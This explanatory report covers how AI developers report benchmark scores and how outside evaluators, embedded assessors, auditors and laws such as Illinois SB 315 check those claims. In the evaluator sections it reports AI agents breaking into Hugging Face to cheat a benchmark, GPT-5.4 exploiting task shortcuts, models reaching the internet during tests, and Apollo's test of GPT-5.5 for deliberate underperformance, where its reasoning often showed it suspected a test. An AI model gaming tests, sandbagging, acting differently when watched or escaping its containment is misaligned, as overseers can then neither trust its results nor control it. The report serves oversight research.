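The changes on the hallucination test, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench made Astra look better, while the other two made it look worse. The Next Web writes that the pattern runs mostly one way, but OpenAI soon reversed the largest changes in Astra's favour. The only changes that lasted were 0.2 points for Astra on Terminal-Bench and, on HealthBench, 1.5 points for Fable 5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 5. However, the version most flattering to Astra was online when most readers could first open the page. OpenAI kept changing the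 figures afterwards, and by 10 September it had raised the FrontierMath score of an older Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, from 87.8% to 90.2%.

OpenAI cited the usual noise in evaluations and told Forlini that the edits were fixes to give the best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, since model versions and settings often change in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious and raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score.

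Noise could easily explain the 0.2-point difference on Terminal-Bench. It is a less convincing explanation for Fable 5.1's drop on FrontierMath, which was equivalent to four of the 41 private problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether noise explains the difference on the hallucination test, because the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 100 items, 4.2% and 2% would be about four errors and two, a difference chance could easily produce. With 5,000 items, they would be 210 and 100, and something about the test must have changed.

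OpenAI's explanations for Sol's ExploitBench score are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that it might go back to reporting 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol. But in its footnote, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which real customers wouldn't face. Astra's 39.0% is seven times the 5.5% in the table but only about three and a half times the 11.5% in the footnote.

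### False numbers and true ones that mislead

A score is false if the test described didn't produce it. A true score can still mislead if readers don't know the test conditions or if it appears next to a score obtained under different ones. False scores and misleading scores call for different remedies.

The public evidence shows misleading scores much more often than false ones. Nobody has shown that OpenAI invented the 25% for o3, but readers naturally assumed that it described the model they would get. A score picked as the best of many variants is real, and so is Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI printed the latter beside a rival's score from a less generous harness. OpenAI withdrew Astra's 2% hallucination rate and Fable 5.1's 78%, which makes them the clearest candidates for false numbers, though they could be genuine results from other runs. LeCun's word "fudged" could mean either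 misleading or false.

False numbers may be more common than this suggests, since they are harder to discover. Anybody can learn from a footnote that two harnesses differ, but an outsider can't discover a false score on a private benchmark without access to the tasks or the records. Epoch's GPQA comparison is only some reassurance, because GPQA is a public test that others can run in an afternoon, and a developer who wanted to invent a result would be unwise to do it there.

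### STREAM and what three model reports left out

STREAM is a 28-item checklist for reporting the results of benchmarks that test whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The items include the number of questions, the exact model version, how the tester got the best performance from it, the uncertainty in the score and how people did on the same test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body that confirms this in the report.

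In these tests a developer may prefer a low score, because a high one suggests that the model is dangerous. A company could test a model with its safeguards on, or make little effort to get good answers from it, and then report reassuring results. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that developers test their models under conditions that are too generous.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they summarise, but reports usually did much worse on any single test. For any one test, the Gemini report at least partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23. None of the three reports included an example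 question, a full account of how the developer had elicited the model's performance, or a description of what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

Some of the omissions changed what the scores seemed to mean.

- The o3 report gave 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology test, so there appeared to be no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later used a harder format in which the model has to find all the correct choices, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.
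- The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added results for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of six tests and about as well on the others. One of these comparisons flatters the model, though, because the experts took the harder format of the virology test.
- Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a single example, readers can't tell whether it requires planning or only the recall of facts.

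All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard, which didn't exist when the reports came out. They reduced this problem by having two people assess most of the tests independently and by inviting the companies to object. They picked some of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report is probably worse.

### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on developers to fill in the missing details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses what is already public. Its software combines information about benchmarks, models and individual test runs from several databases. It shows who reported each score and flags missing settings, gaps in the documentation, and disagreements between reports of the same score. For example, somebody who looks up GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH" can see that the score is for a version called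 MATH-500.

The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing. Where both a developer and a third party had reported a result, the third parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. That comparison may be slightly unfair to developers, because outside testers often use software that records the settings automatically, while a developer may describe them in a document that the system doesn't read.

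For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Epoch's finding on GPQA, which seems to conflict with this, covered one simple test and eight leading models, while the larger collection includes tests on which settings matter much more. The disagreements don't show that developers reported higher scores than others did.

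### What disclosure can fix

Full disclosure would solve most of the problems with true but misleading scores. If OpenAI had put the computing budget and the words "not the version we will sell" beside o3's 25%, few people would have misread it. It would also help to disclose the number of variants a company tried, the harness behind each rival's score and the reason for every revision. Chen would like companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a result, which would take OpenAI very little effort.

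Disclosure can't establish that a score is correct. If Heron's maker published every setting behind its 91%, readers would still not know whether Heron had seen the journeys in training. The passengers' association found the drop to 79% only by testing Heron on new journeys. Detecting contamination, invented results or wrong answer keys on private tests requires somebody else to run the model or inspect the tasks.

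An outside test is also the best protection against omissions, since a developer can document some tests perfectly and leave out others. Astra's poor ranking on GDPval, which OpenAI's launch materials left out, became public because Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the test.

Independent tests are most useful before people have made up their minds. Epoch published its score for o3 only two days after the model's release, but OpenAI's figure of 25% had already been circulating for four months.

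## How outside evaluators get access and keep their independence

An outside evaluator can publish on launch day only if the developer provides the model beforehand. The evaluator then depends on the company whose claims it is checking, and this affects how long it can test, what it can see and sometimes what it writes.

### An investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate. This was an incident investigation rather than a capability test, but it is unusually well documented from the first visit to publication.

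Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers' on-site work at OpenAI was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to work from the incomplete set.

There was also far more material than three people could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or left out key details.

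OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

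Capability tests also require elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. This step matters less to investigators who study what agents have already done. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested models' ability to attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and results were still improving at the highest budget. An evaluator limited to 10 million tokens would have underestimated the models.

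Someone also has to check whether a model's successes are legitimate. When METR tested GPT-5.4, its reviewers found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts. Excluding those successes roughly halved METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle.

### What each kind of access can establish

Different claims require different access.

| Access | Claim an outsider can check | What can still go wrong |
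|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product performs at a stated level | Refusals can hide an ability |
| Early model | The model performs at that level before launch | The released version may differ |
| Safeguards off | The model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability | The model may hold back deliberately |
| Visible reasoning | A score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure | The written reasoning may be incomplete |
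| Weights (the model's internal numbers) | Further training doesn't bring out hidden abilities | The weights don't show how the developer ran its own tests |
| Internal records | A published score is typical of the developer's runs | The developer may choose which records to show |

Outside evaluators often get only a short time with a model before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), two developers gave the longest continuous period they had ever allowed for such testing. One reported three to five weeks, and the other two to three. That is plenty of time for a multiple-choice test like GPQA, but much less adequate for tasks that take a model days, especially if the evaluator has to build a good harness first.

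Access to a model's reasoning can change how evaluators interpret a good result. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, tested whether GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. However, its reasoning showed clear signs in 52% of these samples that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with none in the control condition. Apollo would have missed these signs without access to the reasoning. OpenAI says METR and Apollo have had this kind of access since GPT-5.

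Evaluators can't check some claims through an interface. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's assessment of how far its models can automate AI research. The evidence included private research tests, monitoring for signs that the company's work was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the models. In an earlier review, METR also had written answers from Anthropic and interviews with key employees. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

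Testing most claims about human-level ability doesn't require such deep access. An evaluator with the public interface and a set of new tasks can test whether Astra outperforms a group of people on those tasks. Evaluators need records to answer questions about the developer's own figures, such as how many versions it tried or how many test items were used to calculate Astra's hallucination rate.

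### Five conditions of independence

An evaluator must be free to publish its findings to be independent, though people often call one independent just because it is a separate organisation. If the company could stop the passengers' association from publishing, the association couldn't warn anybody about Heron, even if it paid all its own costs.

The most familiar condition is *who pays*. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture therefore has more to lose than the evaluation fee if it annoys Anthropic. Refusing the developer's money better protects independence, but the evaluator must then find other funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*,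 2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model".

Even when no money changes hands, a company that chooses its own evaluators can pick people who are likely to be sympathetic or who lack the skills to find problems. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators.

A developer that owns or supplies the test tasks could train its model on them or pick ones that suit it. OpenAI, for example, owns many of the FrontierMath problems. It also supplied the malicious queries for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards. UK AISI found a way to get harmful answers to all the queries it tried, which still shows a weakness in the safeguards. A failure to break them would have been less informative, since OpenAI might have chosen queries the safeguards handled well.

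Contracts often determine who can block publication. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause can reasonably protect trade secrets, but it could also stop an evaluator from explaining why a model is dangerous, because the training methods responsible may themselves be a trade secret.

*Who can end access* is harder to settle in a contract, because a developer can honour the present agreement and not offer another. This may be the hardest condition to meet voluntarily. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had the right to publish, but they were still thinking about the future of such access as they wrote.

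### Five evaluators compared

No evaluator in the table below meets all five conditions, and they fall short in different ways.

| Evaluator | Kind of body | What it tests | Access | Developers' influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Length of tasks models can complete; risks from models inside companies | Up to nearly that of an employee | Can require redactions |
| UK AISI | UK government | Cyber abilities and safeguards, among other things | Includes models with safeguards off | Take part voluntarily |
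| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | Security of AI systems | Under voluntary agreements | Take part voluntarily |
| Epoch AI | Non-profit | Mathematics and other benchmarks | Public models and some early ones | OpenAI owns many FrontierMath problems |
| ARC Prize | Non-profit | Learning in unfamiliar games | Developers' interfaces, without private reasoning | Developers' servers receive the semi-private games |

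Public money protects the two government institutes from commercial pressure, but developers can still stop cooperating. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institutes as voluntary. Governments may also have their own reasons to praise or criticise a national company.

Companies that give evaluators deeper access tend to have more control over what gets published. For a report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR tested internal models and read their private reasoning, but each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared. ARC Prize had much shallower access to Astra, but it used its own games and published testing policy, and was free to publish the lower score as well as the flattering one. Shallow access is usually enough to test claims about human-level ability, so giving up deeper access for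 the freedom to publish is a good trade.

### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations, published in May 2026, starts from the sensible idea that the right test setup depends on the claim being tested. It distinguishes three kinds of claim.

- To show what a model can do at its best, the evaluator should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have.
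- To show that one model is better than another, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen beforehand.
- To show that safeguards work, the evaluator should attack them as hard as a realistic adversary would.

Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 supports the first kind of claim, and its 62.7% supports the second. Under the playbook, evaluators should label any comparison between systems with different optimised setups. OpenAI mixed scores from different harnesses in its launch table three months later and should have labelled them more clearly.

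Evaluators should also check for shortcuts, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance, and explain how the cases they find affected the score. If a model is still improving at the largest budget, its score should count only as a lower bound. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

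If a model succeeds at a computer attack only 5% of the time and each attempt costs $100, a success costs $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

Much of this advice suits OpenAI. Generous setups raise scores, and the company asks evaluators to run at least one baseline for its models in Codex, its own coding tool. It also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing companies' models. A rival could fairly object that OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it. In tests of dangerous abilities, however, higher scores make OpenAI's models look worse, so the advice isn't merely self-serving.

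The playbook explains how to run a test but not who should pay for it or control the report. OpenAI addressed control of the report in September, in seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the developer to fix problems before publication. According to Reuters, OpenAI also said that assessors should control their findings, while developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

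### What independent researchers want beyond it

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that month calling for stronger conditions. They want evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. That protection would need to cover lawsuits as well as loss of access, since a small non-profit can hardly afford a court case over whether a finding was confidential. The signatories also argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, which would seem to rule out Accenture as an evaluator at Anthropic.

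In an October proposal, METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. For experiments on unreleased models, METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why some evaluators want to work inside the companies. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which no test of the model can show. These arguments are strong for safety but weaker for a claim that a released product matches people, since anyone can test the product.

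### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, with what he called "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to staff. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, became the first partner. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

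Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication in the negotiations, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over full reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

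On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and much deeper access.

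OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and the non-profit research lab Transluce have described their terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not fixed in the announcement | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of internal risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
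| Conversations with staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Staff authorised by OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) and its monitoring, while Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's job looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

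Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. The best evidence for this comes from Transluce, a participant, which states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, similarly complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages to see what employees tell each other.

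OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. OpenAI's terms with Transluce include some real protections. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. OpenAI's managers therefore can't keep an embarrassing finding from the committee, though sharing it there doesn't make it public.

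Employees may not speak freely to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. One, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the account of the dismissals and said it remained committed to outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the reason, but employees who believe the researchers will probably be more careful with evaluators either way.

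OpenAI's programme is about alignment and safeguards, and none of its four assignments, as announced, includes checking the benchmark scores in the company's next launch table. Transluce's work was due to begin in early December, so its findings probably won't appear before 2027.

### The developers' security concerns

Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test realistic, and had switched off the filters to measure the models' underlying ability. Another tester, Irregular, had meant its test to be isolated. OpenAI notes that these conditions didn't reflect ordinary use. Such conditions make a test informative but also dangerous, so evaluators need to contain models as carefully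 as developers should.

Embedded evaluators could also carry secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters, the companies discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers would discourage staff from talking frankly. A ban on working at two companies at once would make it harder to find evaluators in a field with few qualified people, but it would be workable if it applied only to individuals and not to their organisations. Anthropic has chosen a similar approach. METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

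Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. Like AI developers, banks know more about their own risks than any outsider does. The main difference is that a bank can't decide to stop having examiners.

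## What an audit adds, and where the law requires one

An evaluator tests how well Heron plans new journeys, while an auditor checks whether Heron's maker has good grounds for what it announced. A good result in one doesn't guarantee a good result in the other. Heron might do well on the new journeys even though its maker hid the worst results, and a careful, honest maker might publish a score that later tests don't confirm.

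Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use *evaluation* for any activity that measures a system or the company behind it, and *verification* for confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit can include both. It follows a systematic procedure, and they propose that it draw on private records, so that people who never see the records can rely on its conclusion. Miles Brundage, who drew up the list of ten tasks with Marcus, is at AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of this kind.

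### Auditing a claim to match people

Suppose Heron's maker claims that Heron is at least as good as ticket clerks, citing Heron's score of 91% against the clerks' 84%. The auditor would start with the logs of the run that produced the 91%, which should record which version of Heron took the test, what the harness gave it, and which ticket it chose for each journey. With the harness code and the answer key, the auditor can mark the answers again and rerun a sample of the journeys.

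The auditor should also compare the tested version with the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures, patterns in a model's behaviour that help identify it. In April 2025, such a check could have shown that the o3 on sale wasn't the version behind OpenAI's 25% score on FrontierMath.

Missing results are harder to find, because a company that leaves out a bad run is unlikely to record the omission. But every run uses computing time, so the company's bills may show six runs when the announcement mentions only one. Brundage and colleagues also suggest sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with internal ones, and protecting employees who report omissions.

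The human data need the same attention. Suppose Heron's six runs scored 91%, 88%, 87%, 86%, 85% and 85%, and the recruitment records list 44 clerks, of whom the company excluded four for taking too long. If those four averaged 95%, including them raises the clerks' average from 84% to 85%. Heron's lead is seven points when its best run is compared with the 40 remaining clerks, but only two when its average of 87% is compared with all 44. The company hasn't made up any of these numbers. It may have had a good reason to exclude slow clerks, and the auditor would want to know whether it wrote that rule before or after seeing their scores.

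Even with perfect records, 100 cheap tickets wouldn't show that Heron does a clerk's job as well as a clerk. An auditor who merely confirmed the 91% could make matters worse by making the broader claim seem more credible. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a test's validity as well as its records. The audit report should therefore state the strongest claim the evidence supports, which may be weaker than the advertised one.

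An auditor can't do much of this from public documents. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark in their collection had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. They also left some decisions out of their software, such as pilot runs and commitments made before a test, because there is often no published record of them. With access to OpenAI's records, an auditor could probably settle the argument about Astra's hallucination rate in a day.

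### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can see how much an auditor has checked and how much the auditor has taken on trust.

| Level | Length and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
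| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

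At level 1, auditors accept most of the company's statements at face value. This is a serious limitation for a claim about human-level performance, because the usual worry is that the developer has picked its best result. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect cherry-picking only from level 2 up, so a level 1 audit might well miss Heron's other five runs. At level 2, the auditor also interviews staff in several departments and reads internal records of decisions.

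The two highest levels are for situations where a mistake could be disastrous or the company has strong reasons to cheat. One possible use of level 4 is to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Surprise inspections of data centres would be excessive for a low-stakes claim, such as one about rail tickets.

Audits are still near the bottom of the scale. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. They thought level 2 could become feasible in the first half of the year, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps during 2027 if significant investment began soon. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the access that level 2 requires, but they are assigned to examine risks and safeguards.

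Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if auditing expands, so the timetable and cost estimates deserve a little caution. The levels are useful even to someone who doubts both, because an auditor who uses them has to state what the audit could have missed.

They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change. The claim "Heron is better than clerks" may stop being true after the next update to the model, its harness or the fare tables, so a certificate for that claim should name the version and settings it covers. A dated result such as "Heron averaged 87% over six runs in March", if accurate, remains true after such updates.

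### The client who pays the auditor

Financial auditing is the closest precedent. Companies let outside accountants inspect confidential records, and investors who will never see the records rely on the accountants' opinion. The accountants check particular figures and the internal controls meant to keep them accurate.

Accountants share a set of rules for counting money, but nobody yet has comparable rules for measuring human-level ability. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) has no universally accepted audit criteria. Until it does, an auditor can confirm that Heron beat 44 clerks on 100 journeys, but has no agreed standard for deciding whether that amounts to "human level".

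Financial auditing also shows how audits can go wrong. Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, both collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. Brundage and colleagues cite these cases as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be less thorough, even if the current fee doesn't depend on the verdict.

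One common safeguard is to treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. This limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are few possible clients. A firm that earns equal fees from five clients gets 20% from each, and it would need seven to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could also take on other kinds of client. They would prefer auditors not to depend on the audited company's money at all, and they wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

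After Enron, the United States also created a board to oversee the auditors of publicly traded companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This seems more promising than a limit on fees, because it gives auditors a reason not to be lenient.

Such a board couldn't remove what accountants call the *expectations gap*. Many people believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise considerably less. A reader who saw "independently audited" beside "human-level AI" would probably assume that the auditor had confirmed the AI was human-level, when the auditor might have checked only some safety paperwork.

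### The Illinois law

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual independent audit of any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later.

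The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, and assesses the developer's internal controls. A framework is the developer's own written plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes these audits as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended, similar to the audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires.

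The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't set a required level of safety. A developer could therefore pass the audit easily by writing an undemanding framework and following it. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the Act doesn't expressly require the auditor to test a model.

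Under the Act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor has to sign the report, which must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and there is no cooling-off period for people who move between the two. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group, like the one Accenture has with Anthropic, would disqualify a firm.

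The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase is familiar in accounting, but frontier AI had no such standards when Brundage and colleagues wrote. Unless someone writes them before 2028, each auditor will have to decide what the phrase means.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but must explain in general terms what it removed and why.

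A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A thorough audit could easily cost more than that first penalty. Companies of this size will probably worry more about the embarrassment than the fine.

### California's voluntary scheme

California took a less strict approach with SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law provides for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. They must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify the safety standards.

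The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version of the law that would have given companies civil immunity for harms caused by an AI system if a private body had certified the system. This would have made certification very attractive to companies, but would also have put the certifying bodies under great pressure to grant it. McNerney's list of what the final law does doesn't include the immunity.

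Without a reward for taking part or a penalty for refusing, the companies with the most to hide can decline an audit. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about voluntary auditing in general, noting that careful developers pay for it while careless ones save the money. Some companies may still take part if large customers ask for an independent assessment before they buy.

California and New York also have laws specifically for frontier developers, but neither requires an audit like Illinois's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the annual audit the Illinois law's most significant difference from the other two.

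### Do these rules reach claims about human-level ability?

The audits required by law mostly don't test claims that AI has reached human level. Under the Illinois Act, OpenAI could announce that Astra outperforms educated adults at everything, base this on a comparison with a badly chosen group of adults, and still receive a clean audit. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements, and the auditor has to consider that rule. But the rule covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether the developer follows its framework. Even these statements are exempt if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

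The Act's only comparison with people is in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a developer reported that its model fell well short of experts at designing a pathogen, an auditor would have reason to examine the human baseline and how the developer elicited the model's abilities. A claim about AGI should face the same scrutiny, but under the Act that scrutiny is relevant only when the ability is dangerous.

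The European code of practice for general-purpose AI is also about risk, but its scope is broader. Brundage and colleagues judge that it fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Their definition of unintended behaviour includes serious accidents caused by a system's lack of capability. An exaggerated claim of human-level ability could therefore matter if it persuaded a hospital to rely on an inadequate model, but only because of the risk to patients. The list would still not cover a harmless exaggeration.

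The proposal for assurance levels has the same limit, since it covers developers' claims about safety and security. Most of its methods would work just as well for a claim about ability. For example, an auditor can reproduce a company's internal tests whether the company hopes for a high score or a low one.

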